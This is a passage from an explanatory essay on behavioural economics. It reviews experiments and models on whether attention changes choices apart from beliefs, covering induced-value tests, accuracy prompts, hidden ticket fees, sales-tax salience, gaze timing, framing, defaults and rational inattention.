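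In an induced-value experiment, the experimenter decides what everything is worth. Ten cents is worth the same whether it comes from a dime or a red box, so any difference in how strongly people respond to the two must come from beliefs or attention. Someone who always chose the more valuable option would be about 13 percentage points more likely to choose an option when any part of it gained 10 cents. Before participants saw any messages, they came close to this only for Option A's sure money, with an increase of 12.8 points. The increase was 9.6 points for the coins, 4.5 for the boxes and 1.4 for the lottery, which didn't appear on the decision screens.

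Conlon checked beliefs with a quiz after the last choice. Ninety-five percent of participants knew what all the coins were worth, and 74 percent also matched every colour of every box to its value. The differences in responsiveness were almost the same among this 74 percent as among all participants, so false beliefs can't explain them.

From the 21st choice on, most participants saw a line at the top of the screen giving the value of one part of Option B, for example that 12 pennies add $0.12. Conlon had told them that the computer picked this part at random and that it was no more likely to matter than the others. They had to answer a question about this correctly before they could go on, but because of a coding error, there is no record of how many got it right the first time. Participants learned little from the messages, since those who never saw one did just as well in the final quiz.

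The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to choose Option B when the part in question gained 10 cents.

| Part that the message described | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Any part, all participants | 7.4 | 12.5 |
| Any part, participants who got the whole quiz right | 7.4 | 13.2 |
| A coin, all participants | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| A box, all participants | 4.7 | 13.2 |

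The messages made people 69 percent more responsive to the attribute they described. Among those who demonstrably knew its value, the increase was 77 percent. Responsiveness to the other attributes fell by 10 percent. This loss is small for each attribute, but together the losses cancel about three quarters of the gain, so the messages mostly shifted attention from the other attributes to the one described.

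The coins are the strictest test because adults living in America already know that two dimes make 20 cents. The effect there is statistically clear but much smaller than for the boxes, at about a fifth. The box results could also mean that participants were unsure of the values while choosing and worked them out for the quiz. Conlon's best evidence against this comes from choices 41 to 60. When the message disappeared without a replacement, people kept responding strongly to the part it had described. When a message about a different part replaced it, their response to the original part fell to the level expected without any message. Someone who has read the value of a gold box 20 times doesn't forget it when the screen starts mentioning nickels, but her attention can easily shift.

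Participants may also have tried to please the experimenter. When Conlon asked them how they had made their choices, only seven mentioned the messages and none mentioned his aims, though he concedes he can't completely rule out this explanation.

### What people put in place of a neglected fact

The messages also made Option B more popular by 2.2 percentage points, even though they described good and bad values equally often. Conlon uses this increase to work out people's default value for a neglected attribute.

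Suppose a box is equally likely to be worth 0, 10 or 20 cents, and a participant gives it an attention weight of 0.4. If her default is the average of 10 cents, she values the box at 6, 10 or 14 cents, which average 10. If a message raises her attention to 1, she values it at 0, 10 or 20 cents, which also average 10, so the message shouldn't make her choose Option B more often overall. But if her default is zero, she first values the box at 0, 4 or 8 cents, which average 4, and full attention adds 6 cents on average. If participants choose Option B more often after the message, this therefore suggests that people value what they neglect at zero, or at least at less than its average.

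The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that attention shifted. The increase was 4.1 points for messages about boxes but only 1.3 for messages about coins, which could be due to chance. Conlon's public registration of the experiment, *Attentional Persuasion* (2022), lists attention as the main outcome and doesn't mention average demand for Option B. But a smaller experiment with 211 people supports his conclusion. Option B was the better choice 70 percent of the time, but without messages people picked it only 41 percent of the time. Even messages about parts that had no bearing on which option was better reduced mistakes by 4.6 points, apparently because they made Option B as a whole look more valuable.

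After reading the lottery's rules, participants thought on average that they had a 27 percent chance of winning, when the true chance was about 10 percent. In the last 20 choices, Conlon told a third of them the true odds. This was bad news about Option A, but the message made them 5.1 points more likely to choose it. Another third saw almost the same message without the odds and became 9.1 points more likely to choose it. The 4-point difference estimates how much the bad news itself reduced choices of Option A.

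With a default of zero, the formula can explain this. In the early choices, people responded to the lottery about 0.11 times as strongly as they did to sure money. At that weight, someone who believes she has a 27 percent chance of winning $1 values the lottery at about 3 cents. If she learns that the chance is 10 percent and gives it her full attention, she values the lottery at 10 cents. Correcting her belief makes the lottery more attractive as long as her attention weight rises above 0.3.

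The lottery doesn't isolate attention as well as the coins do. Conlon asked about the odds at the start, and his final quiz covered only Option B. By the 61st choice, some participants may have forgotten that there was a lottery. If so, the message restored a belief they had lost.

Conlon's coins and boxes had almost the same range of values, so neither focusing nor relative thinking can explain why people responded twice as strongly to coins, and Gabaix's sparsity model can't explain it by the stakes. Salience theory fits the results better, because the most prominent amount on the screen got the most attention and the lottery, which wasn't on the screen, got the least. People also responded 26 percent less to a part whose value never changed than to the parts that varied, as a theory based on surprise would predict.

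### Separating attention from preference

Economists often give people information to find out what they care about. For example, they might tell some students what graduates in a subject earn and see whether more of them choose it. Conlon's lottery shows that this method can be badly misleading. A researcher who compared the people who learned the true odds with those who saw no message would find that lower odds made the lottery more popular, and might wrongly conclude that people prefer a lower chance of winning.

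A common improvement is to give everyone a message about the same attribute and vary only the value it reports. This keeps attention to that attribute constant, so the estimated preference at least has the right sign. But its size is still wrong, because the message draws attention to one attribute and not to whatever the researcher compares it with. Conlon's solution is to run two such experiments in parallel, one with messages about boxes and one with messages about coins. He then divides the response to boxes in the first by the response to coins in the second. The formula gives

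response to boxes ÷ response to coins = (v_box × θ_box) ÷ (v_coin × θ_coin)

If the messages raise attention to the same level in both experiments, the two θs cancel, leaving only the preferences. He could check this because the true ratio was 1.

| Method | Response to boxes | Response to coins | Implied value of boxes relative to coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5.4 | 10.2 | 53% |
| Messages about a coin only | 3.7 | 12.1 | 31% |
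| Messages about a box only | 13.3 | 9.1 | 147% |
| Parallel experiments | 13.3 | 12.1 | 110% |

The last estimate does not differ significantly from the true value. Among people who answered every quiz question correctly, it is about 20 percent too high, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The method also requires messages that raise attention equally, which researchers can test with invented goods but usually not with university courses or cars. When this assumption holds, the method can show whether a buyer has stopped caring about a laptop's upkeep or has only stopped thinking about it.

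### Sharing headlines one could judge to be false

In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that people distinguished true headlines from false ones much better when asked whether a headline was accurate than when asked whether they would share it. The researchers argue that people often don't think about accuracy when they decide what to share. To test this, they asked some participants to rate the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19 before the sharing task. This nearly tripled sharing discernment, which is how much more willing people are to share true headlines than false ones.

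Later estimates are smaller. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, average willingness to share false headlines was 34.1 without a prompt and 30.9 with one. For true headlines it was 39.6 and 40.4, a difference that could be due to chance. They describe these results as a 10 percent drop in willingness to share false news and a 72 percent rise in discernment, the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines. The second percentage is large because the gap was only about 5 points without a prompt.

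In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated the COVID-19 experiment with 701 people and found no significant effect. After they added another 882 people, discernment was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it, a small but statistically significant difference (uncorrected p = 0.017).

Researchers who disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on American conservatives analysed the evidence together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. They pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and ran the analysis in 70 ways. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70, although the effect of the single-headline prompt differed by party.

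The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), describes the pooled effect as small, absent in some of the experiments, and weaker for one prompt than for several in quick succession. Two of the three researchers behind the replication helped write the statement. It also cites a study in 16 countries, in which thinking about accuracy improved sharing in some countries but not in those where more people believed the misinformation. The attention account predicts this result, because thinking about accuracy can't stop people from sharing a false headline that they believe.

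It is harder to establish whether the prompts leave beliefs unchanged. People learn nothing about later headlines from rating one unrelated headline. But some of the prompts that Pennycook and Rand pooled convey information. One is a statement that most other people think it very important to share only accurate news, and another is a set of tips for spotting false stories. The single-headline prompt is the better test of attention, and it reduced willingness to share false headlines by 8.2 percent. Roozenbeek and colleagues, like the original researchers, found that the prompt had more effect on headlines that people perceived as less accurate, which suggests that people were using their own judgement of each headline.

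In these experiments, though, people may not have had that judgement until the prompt led them to make one. A shopper knows about sales tax before she enters the shop, but a person who sees a headline for the first time may share it without deciding whether it is true. If the prompt makes her decide, it has given her a new belief, even though she formed it from what she already knew. Asking her opinion of each headline first wouldn't settle the matter, because the question would itself be an accuracy prompt. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Chinese readers both judged claims and said whether they would share them, and the researchers warn that this procedure may have made them more attentive to accuracy. The readers were also more willing to share the claims they had misjudged, so at least some sharing of misinformation comes from false beliefs.

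### How firmly each design excludes belief change

The more firmly a design excludes belief change, the less it tends to resemble everyday life.

| Evidence | How firmly it excludes belief change | What could still have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon's messages about coins | Very firmly | A guess about what the experimenter wanted |
| Conlon's messages about boxes | Firmly | Confidence about the values while choosing |
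| Gambles with every payoff and probability stated | Fairly firmly | Whether people had taken in every line, and what they inferred from the wording |
| Conlon's lottery message without the odds | Moderately | Whether people remembered the lottery at all |
| Chetty and colleagues' price tags | Moderately for the tax rate, weakly for the total price | What shoppers thought they would pay |
| Accuracy prompts | Weakly | Whether people had formed any view of a headline before the prompt |

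Conlon's coin experiment shows that attention can change choices while beliefs about the options stay fixed. In the supermarket study, inattention to a known tax is the most likely explanation for most of the drop in sales, but we can't tell from the data how many customers had misjudged the bill. The accuracy-prompt experiments are good evidence that people don't always use their judgement when they share news, but they can't show that people already held a belief that the prompt brought to mind.

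## How large and how reliable are the effects?

Conlon's participants chose between invented goods for small sums. Field experiments involve real purchases and many more people, but they control beliefs less tightly. Some find large effects and others find none.

### Fees shown early or late

Until August 2015, the ticket resale site StubHub showed every price with its fees included. For about ten days that month, in an experiment with several million American visitors, it showed a random half of them prices without the fee, which was roughly 15 percent, and added it only on the checkout page. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, found that visitors who saw the fee only at checkout were 14.1 percent more likely to buy something. They spent about 21 percent more overall, partly because those who bought chose tickets that cost about 5 percent more. Buyers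 in this group were also more likely to choose seats in the first four rows.

These percentages are relative to a purchase rate that StubHub kept confidential. If 5 visitors in 100 normally bought a ticket, a 14.1 percent increase would mean 0.7 extra buyers per 100. A change of presentation can therefore raise a company's revenue by a fifth without changing whether most visitors buy.

In the click data, visitors who hadn't yet seen the fee were 19 percent more likely to select a ticket. When they saw the fee at checkout, only 18.5 percent completed the purchase, compared with 33.4 percent of the group that had already seen it. Many people changed their minds, but not enough to offset the larger number who had started a purchase.

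While browsing, the two groups had different information, so some visitors probably had false beliefs about what they would pay. At checkout, however, everyone saw the full price, so buyers knew what they were paying. Blake and colleagues assume that some buyers went ahead because giving up a ticket they had already picked felt like a loss, or because they didn't want to search again. Neither reason involves putting a low attention weight on the fee. The experiment is good evidence that the order in which buyers see facts affects what they purchase, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

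An earlier test on the same site gave a similar result with less certainty. In 2012, StubHub showed fees upfront for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and visitors were about 12 percent less likely to buy tickets for those matches (p = 0.076).

At a German cinema, by contrast, hiding the surcharge for 3D films until checkout left total demand unchanged. In a study of more than 34,000 of its online customers, more people started a purchase when the surcharge was hidden, but more of them also dropped out when they saw it. The researchers argued that late fees have little effect online because customers can cancel so easily. Blake and colleagues reply that cancelling was just as easy on StubHub. The results may differ because a person who abandons a ticket on StubHub has to compare a long list of seats again, while a cinema customer has usually already chosen a film. StubHub visitors who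 saw the fee late did go back to look at other tickets more often, but neither study tested this explanation.

### How much of a sales tax people count

Chetty and colleagues estimated that supermarket shoppers gave sales tax a weight of 0.35, but with a wide margin of error. In *Attention Variation and Welfare* (2016), Taubinsky and Rees-Jones obtained a more precise estimate from 2,998 online shoppers in the 45 American states with a sales tax. Each shopper set the highest tag price she would pay for each of 20 household products. In the first round, one group faced no tax, another faced the normal tax in their city, and a third group faced triple that tax. In the second round, nobody faced a tax. About a quarter of participants received a $20 budget and had one of their decisions carried out.

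Suppose a shopper would pay up to $10 for a product without tax. With a tax of 7.3 percent, the average in the study, she should accept a tag price of at most $9.32, because the tax brings that to $10. On average, participants reacted as if the tax were a quarter of its real size. A shopper who did so would accept a tag price of up to $9.82 and could pay $10.54 for something worth $10 to her.

When the tax tripled, the average weight rose from about 0.25 to just under 0.5. This fits Gabaix's sparsity model, in which people attend more to an attribute when they have more to lose by ignoring it. But the mistake also became more expensive, because attention only roughly doubled and so the ignored part of the tax grew. At a weight of 0.5, the same shopper would accept a tag price of about $9.01 and could pay almost $11 in total.

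At the end of the study, 52 percent of participants gave their local tax rate exactly, and the average answer was 7.05 percent, compared with a true average of 7.32 percent. Ignorance of the rate therefore doesn't explain these results. The measured weight captures any reason for underreacting to the tax, so it could still reflect rounding or forgetting as well as inattention.

The estimates depend on a correction for drift between the rounds. In the group that never faced a tax, people's maximum prices fell by an average of 42 cents, about as much as the entire tax on a $6 product. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones used this group to remove the drift from the other two. They also excluded the 29 percent of people who couldn't say which tax applied to their decisions. Including them lowered the weights, but people still paid more attention to the tripled tax.

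People also vary widely around these averages. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones asked participants whether they would have chosen higher prices without the tax, and used the answers to sort them into groups. Accounting for these differences at least triples their estimate of the economic cost of a hidden tax, because some of the buyers are people who overlook the tax rather than those who value the product most.

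Feldman, Goldin and Homonoff (2017), in *Raising the Stakes*, found no sign that a higher tax attracts more attention. They gave 227 Princeton students $18 a round to spend on goods such as Nutella and pens, with a tax of either 8 or 22 percent. Final prices were the same at both rates, so a jar of Nutella that cost $3.49 with tax was priced at $3.23 before the 8 percent tax and $2.86 before the 22 percent tax. Students spent more when the tags left out the tax than when the tags included it, by 17 cents a round at the low rate, which could be chance, and by $1.07 at the high rate.

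People who ignore a tax overspend more when the tax is larger. If students had paid equal attention to both taxes, the effect at 22 percent should have been about 2.4 times the effect at 8 percent. It was about 6 times as large, which suggests that they paid less attention to the higher tax. Feldman and colleagues propose that people disregard unwelcome facts about something they already want to buy, and that a higher tax is less welcome.

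Feldman and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. The share of the low tax that students ignored, divided by the share of the high tax they ignored, was 0.40, with a standard error of 0.53. A ratio above 1 would mean that they paid more attention to the higher tax. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones estimated the same ratio at 1.42, just inside the 95 percent confidence interval for the students. Participants in the two experiments also made different kinds of decisions, and Feldman and colleagues point out that people may consider a tax differently when they name a maximum price than when they decide whether to buy something. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's sample was far larger, so their result deserves more weight, at least for decisions like the ones they studied.

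### Looking time and the gaze model

Eye-tracking offers a more direct measure of attention than purchases do. People tend to look longer at the option they go on to choose, but this could be because they already prefer it. The attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel developed in 2010, proposes that looking also affects the choice. In the model, a person accumulates evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead, and evidence for an option builds more slowly while she looks away from it. At each moment, the balance of evidence moves towards the option she is looking at by

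d × (A_seen − θ × A_unseen) + noise

where the two A's are the values of the options she is and isn't looking at, d is the speed at which evidence builds, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the unseen option. It works like an attention weight that changes whenever her eyes move.

Suppose she is choosing between two snacks worth 5 and 4 to her, and θ is 0.3. While she looks at the better snack, the evidence moves towards it at a rate of 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8. While she looks at the worse snack, the evidence moves towards that one at 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. On average, the evidence moves towards the worse snack if she spends more than about 60 percent of the time looking at it. If the worse snack were worth only 2, she would have to look at it more than about 90 percent of the time. If it were worth 1, the evidence would move towards the better snack even while she looked at the worse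 one. According to the model, directing someone's gaze mainly affects choices between options they value about equally.

To test whether looking has a causal effect on choices, experimenters have to control what people look at. Bordalo and colleagues describe an experiment by Pachur and colleagues that varied how long people saw the gains or losses in a gamble. Seeing the losses for longer made people's choices more loss-averse.

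Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, claimed that timing alone can steer moral choices. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target and asked for a decision as soon as the participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, or after three seconds if that hadn't happened. Participants chose the target 58.2 percent of the time in the main experiment (20 people) and 55.4 percent in a repeat (21 people), compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Nothing on the screen favoured either answer, and participants said they hadn't noticed any link between their eye movements and the timing.

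Newell and Le Pelley (2018) challenged this result. Pärnamets and colleagues' main analysis excluded trials that reached the three-second limit. In those trials, people may have barely looked at the target because they already preferred the other answer. If so, excluding the trials would make the target look more popular than it was. When Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment and included these trials, the effect on moral choices disappeared, although Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their effect survived the same check.

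Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, ran a preregistered replication with 56 students, using moral questions on which a pilot group had split almost evenly. Students chose the target 62.7 percent of the time when trials that timed out were excluded, but only 52.3 percent when they were included.

In the replication, about 24 percent of the moral trials timed out, and students chose the target in only 20 percent of those. If the timing had no influence and students chose the target in exactly half of all trials, dropping the time-outs would still raise the figure to about 59 percent. Most of the apparent effect in this replication therefore comes from excluding the time-outs.

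The remaining 2.3 percentage points amount to about one extra choice of the target in every 43 trials. That difference was statistically significant in a simple test but not in a model that allowed for variation between people and questions (p = 0.087). Falandays and Spivey suggest that Newell and Le Pelley found no effect because their participants had firmer opinions on the questions. This explanation fits the gaze model, but no single experiment has confirmed it by varying how firmly people hold their opinions. At most, the evidence supports a small effect of timing on people's answers to moral questions they are undecided about.

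### Salience theory in the laboratory

In Bordalo and colleagues' experiment on the Allais choices, linking the payoffs of two gambles changed which one people chose, as salience theory predicts. Two other research groups have since reported similar results.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster applied the idea to skewness in an experiment. A gamble is right-skewed if it offers a small chance of a large gain, as a lottery ticket does. People often like such gambles, according to salience theory because the large prize attracts attention. But if two right-skewed gambles pay out their large prizes together, the prizes no longer contrast with each other, and the contrast between the low payoffs can stand out more. The theory predicts that people may then prefer the less skewed gamble. Bordalo and colleagues count the results as support for the theory.

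The main objection concerns the tables experimenters usually use to show people that payoffs are linked. These tables list the possible states, which can split one outcome across several rows. Psychologists have found that people give an outcome more weight when it appears in two rows than in one, even if its total probability is the same, an effect they call event-splitting.

The second Allais pair shows the problem. When an experimenter describes the gambles separately, the riskier gamble's 67 percent chance of paying nothing and the safer gamble's 34 percent chance of paying $2,400 each appear on one line. When the experimenter lists the linked states, each appears on two lines. The 67 percent is split into 66 and 1 percent, and the 34 percent into 33 and 1 percent. Both splits make the safer gamble look better, so event-splitting predicts the same switch to the safer gamble as salience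 theory does.

In *Salience or event-splitting?*, Loewenfeld and Zheng separated the explanations by keeping the number of lines the same and changing only how the payoffs lined up, for both the Allais and the skewness experiments. They concluded that event-splitting explained most of the earlier findings, and they found no consistent effect of how the payoffs lined up. This weakens the case for salience theory's account of risk, but not the case that presentation affects choice, because splitting a line in two changes the presentation while leaving every payoff and probability the same.

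*Do Losses Matter?* (Mittone and Papi, 2023) varied the interface participants used to choose between a safe and a risky lottery with the same expected value. One safe lottery gave an 80 percent chance of winning 7.60 points and a 20 percent chance of losing 0.40, while one risky lottery gave a 40 percent chance of winning 17.22 points and a 60 percent chance of losing 1.48. Some participants saw everything at once, others looked at one lottery at a time, and a third group compared the lotteries one feature at a time.

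An interface that had people compare lotteries feature by feature made them choose the safe lottery more often. But when Mittone and Papi added the same amount to every payoff so that nobody could lose anything, the same interface made people choose the risky lottery more often. They had preregistered the prediction that it would increase risk-taking in both cases, and they explained the reversal only after seeing the results. A designer may therefore be able to change people's choices without being able to predict the direction.

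### Emphasis in politics

In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997), Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed people one of two news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which presented it either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. People who saw the free-speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. The researchers argued that the stories changed how much weight viewers gave to considerations they already had, such as public order, without changing the considerations themselves.

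Leeper and Slothuus reached the opposite conclusion in *Can Citizens Be Framed?*. They separated a message's emphasis from its information and found that the information changed people's opinions but the emphasis did not.

The two conclusions differ largely because the experiments varied different things. A news story about disorder at a rally reminds viewers that order matters, but it may also lead them to think that this rally is dangerous. Someone who learns that will reasonably give public order more weight, so a change in its reported importance could result from either attention or new information. The Klan experiment shows the combined effect of both in a realistic story, while Leeper and Slothuus tried to measure the effect of emphasis alone.

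Their result means that differences between news frames are weak evidence of a pure attention effect unless the stories contain the same facts. Emphasis could still have effects in other settings. People who have already heard both sides of a political argument may not need a reminder of either, whereas Conlon's participants had to compare six parts of an unfamiliar option 80 times.

Survey experiments can also exaggerate how much one fact will matter in an election. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between invented candidates, each described by a short list of attributes. In *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, Fu and Li (2025) model the weights on these attributes as shares that add up to 1. If the weights are equal, corruption gets half the weight in a list of two attributes but a tenth in a list of ten. They report that an attribute's effect does shrink, and can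 reverse, as the list gets longer. They also cite a study in which voters punished corruption in a survey experiment but not when they received the same information about their own mayor.

### When a large effect is likely

Presentation should matter most when two options are nearly tied, partly because a small shift can then reverse the choice. When the laptop buyer halved her attention to upkeep, the comparison shifted by $65 in favour of M. This changed her choice because she had preferred O by only $30, but it would not have changed the choice of someone who preferred O by $100. The gaze model makes the same prediction. Direct experimental evidence is more limited, because Falandays and Spivey chose evenly divided questions but did not compare them with otherwise similar questions on which people had firm views.

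Some experimental evidence suggests that people are less attentive when the stakes are low. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found that people gave a tax more weight when it was larger, and also when the product was worth more than $5 to them. Feldman and colleagues did not find that people gave larger taxes more weight. Both experiments used cheap household goods or snacks, so applying the result to mortgages or pensions is conjecture. Even where attention rises with the stakes, it may not rise fast enough to reduce the money people lose through their mistakes.

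Presentation may also matter more when options have many attributes, though this is a conjecture. With a longer list, a designer can move more facts out of sight, and a person is less likely to weigh them all. But Fu and Li's results suggest that each fact also counts for less when there are more of them, so highlighting any one might do less. The experiments described here don't show which tendency is stronger.

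The effects may be larger when a choice is unfamiliar. On StubHub, showing the fee late raised spending by about 22 percent among new visitors and 15 percent among those who had visited at least ten times. This difference could be due to chance, and frequent visitors may differ from new ones in other ways, such as income. Familiarity doesn't remove the effect. Americans pay sales tax constantly and most know the rate, yet shoppers in Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's study ignored about three quarters of the tax.

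## Can a Bayesian model absorb the effect after all?

Shoppers in Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's study had a good idea of their local tax rate, but on average they acted as if it were a quarter of its size. A defender of the Bayesian model could accept this and similar results and still deny that attention has any effect of its own. On this view, anyone who chooses differently when a screen display changes has learned something from the change, or has failed to learn or recall something. This defence is partly convincing, but it doesn't explain all of the evidence.

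### Emphasis as evidence

Speakers usually have a reason for choosing one description over another, and listeners can learn from that choice. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. Descriptions with the same literal meaning can fail this test. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain how this might work for ground beef, which people rate more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Shoppers who don't know what is normal for beef may infer from the first label that beef is typically less lean, and from the second that it is typically less fatty.

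In *Framing Effects*, an encyclopaedia entry, Sher and McKenzie apply the idea to research teams, which get more funding when a report gives their success rate instead of the equivalent failure rate. They argue that people are more likely to mention a team's success rate when the team impresses them. Suppose that speakers do this for 70 percent of impressive teams and 40 percent of weak ones. A manager who considers a team equally likely to be either, and then hears its success rate, should raise her probability that it is impressive to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 64 percent, because the wording is evidence of the team's quality.

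Defaults can convey information in the same way. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein studied organ donation and retirement saving in *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (2006). When they asked people to act as policymakers, those willing to donate their own organs were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants inferred that a policymaker who chose this default probably thought people ought to donate. The researchers concluded that defaults work partly because people take them as recommendations. Another team later repeated and extended the work in a preregistered experiment with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*.

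If people treat a default as advice, its effect should depend on who they think chose it and why. Krijnen (2018) warns policymakers that people consider the beliefs and intentions of whoever designed a choice, and can therefore decide against what the designer wanted. For example, a customer may avoid a preselected account if they suspect the bank chose it because it brings in the most fees.

Other explanations of framing don't involve any inference about the speaker. In one, called query theory, someone who reads "lean" first recalls favourable things about the beef, which leads her to recall more favourable things overall (Leong, 2017). Query theory and the inference explanation both predict that the "lean" label will make beef more attractive, so the usual experiments can't distinguish between them.

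One way to separate a salience effect from Bayesian learning is to choose the emphasis at random and tell people so. A Bayesian who knows that a computer picked a message by chance learns nothing from which one it picked. Conlon's participants knew that his messages were random, yet they still responded much more strongly to whichever attribute the message described. Some may have read an intention into the messages out of conversational habit, but a Bayesian would not draw that inference, so the Bayesian model still could not explain their response.

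This result shows that emphasis can work without leaking information, but not that it usually does. Outside the laboratory, someone has normally chosen what to emphasize, and people are often right to wonder why. Information leakage is therefore probably part of many framing and default effects, but Sher and McKenzie leave open whether it explains the best-known framing experiment, in which 600 people face a deadly disease. Most participants prefer saving 200 of them for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the experimenter describes the certain outcome as 400 deaths, most prefer the gamble.

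### Paying to learn

Rational inattention offers the Bayesian a more general defence. In this theory, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, people don't know everything about their options, and they decide what to find out by comparing the benefit with the effort. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply it to a choice between separate options, such as a bus and a train. The person picks whatever way of learning and choosing gives the highest value of

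expected value of the chosen option − λ × mutual information

where λ is the cost of a unit of information. Mutual information is the average fall in her uncertainty between her prior belief, the one she starts with, and her posterior. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible state of the world. It is zero when she is certain and log n when n states are equally likely. Matějka and McKay suggest thinking of the cost as a price per yes-or-no question, since the information cost is proportional to the expected number of such questions she needs to ask.

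They prove that when λ is above zero, the probability that she chooses option i is

Pᵢ(v) = Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/λ) ÷ Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/λ)

where vᵢ is the option's true value to her. Pᵢ⁰ is the probability that she would choose option i before she processes any information about the actual state. It depends on her prior beliefs and on λ. If information is free, she always chooses the best option. As information gets more expensive, she relies more on her prior beliefs and less on the facts, and if λ is high enough she simply takes the option that looked best at the start.

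Changing how easy a fact is to find can therefore change what the buyer chooses. Suppose she knows that laptop M is $100 better than O before upkeep, but doesn't know how much more M costs to maintain. She thinks the difference is equally likely to be $70 or $130. It is actually $130, so O is better by $30. Since neither laptop looks better at the start, P⁰ is one half for each, and she correctly chooses O with probability 1/(1 + exp(−30/λ)).

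This probability is 95 percent if the shop prints upkeep clearly, so that λ is $10, and 62 percent if the shop moves upkeep into the small print, which raises λ to $60. In the second case, learning the exact figure would take effort worth about $42 and improve her purchase by only $15 on average, so she is right not to bother. All the beliefs she forms follow the rules of probability.

The model has to be extended to cover the highlighting of one attribute among several, because Matějka and McKay use a single λ for all information. Suppose two other laptops differ only in battery life and upkeep. The difference in battery life is worth $40 to the buyer and the difference in upkeep $70, and she thinks each is equally likely to favour either laptop. The first actually has the better battery, and the second is cheaper to maintain. Two versions of a website contain the same true facts. She buys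 the first laptop if she sees the version that makes batteries effortless to compare and upkeep too tedious to compare, and the second if she sees the version that does the reverse.

The theory also explains some of the evidence on attention. Tripling the value of every option has the same effect on choice as cutting λ to a third, so people should attend more when more is at stake, as Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found when they tripled a tax. Adding an option can also make someone more likely to choose an existing one, which can't happen if people choose by value plus random noise.

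These successes are limited because λ is an input to the theory. In the laptop example, the shop changed the buyer's decision by changing λ. A Bayesian model that includes this step can represent the influence of presentation, but it does not reduce that influence to the content of a message.

The theory also predicts little about what a particular display will do. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for any one prior, rational inattention can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model if the information cost takes a suitable form. Additive random utility models are the large family in which people choose by value plus noise. An economist who can pick the cost function after seeing the data can therefore fit very many patterns of choice, so a good fit is weak evidence that people are allocating their attention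 well.

Rational inattention makes a distinctive prediction about what people believe. A buyer who chose M because she hadn't read the small print would be 62 percent confident that its extra upkeep was only $70, so she would probably give the wrong figure if asked. A buyer who knows the figure but underweights it would answer $130. The shoppers who could state their tax rate look more like the second buyer, although a defender of rational inattention can reply that remembering also takes effort, and that a direct question makes the effort worthwhile.

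The two accounts also differ on what people use in place of a fact they neglect. A Bayesian who doesn't look something up uses the value she expects it to have. Conlon tentatively finds that the default is below the average, which the effort of looking things up, however great, would not explain.

Rational inattention also poorly explains involuntary attention, such as the party guest's glance at a red jacket. Saying that red jackets take little effort to look at describes what happened, but doesn't make the glance a good use of her attention.

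### Persuading someone who may not be listening

Economists have used the same approach to study senders who know that attention is scarce. In Dall'Ara (2025), in *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver*, a sender such as an advertiser wants someone to act, for instance by buying a product, whatever its quality. He decides how much his message will reveal. She then chooses an effort e, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that she takes the message in. Her choice of effort maximises

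e × Δ − λk(e)

where Δ is how much the information would improve her decision on average and λk(e) is the cost of the effort. The sender now has to consider whether she pays attention as well as what she does if she does. When the values of buyers' alternatives follow a distribution with a single peak, his best policy is to reveal quality accurately when it is low and to say only that it is above some threshold when it is high. He also reveals more when attention has a small cost than when it is free, because a message that tells her too little isn't worth her effort.

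Whether competition between senders helps the receiver depends on how they can influence her attention. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) considers doctors choosing between two drugs. It cites an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's published research relevant to general practice. Drug companies may not falsify facts, but they can design pamphlets so that the most favourable evidence stands out. In the model, however, when processing information takes enough effort, two competing companies provide as much information as the doctor would want to process, because she could learn from one if the other withheld information.

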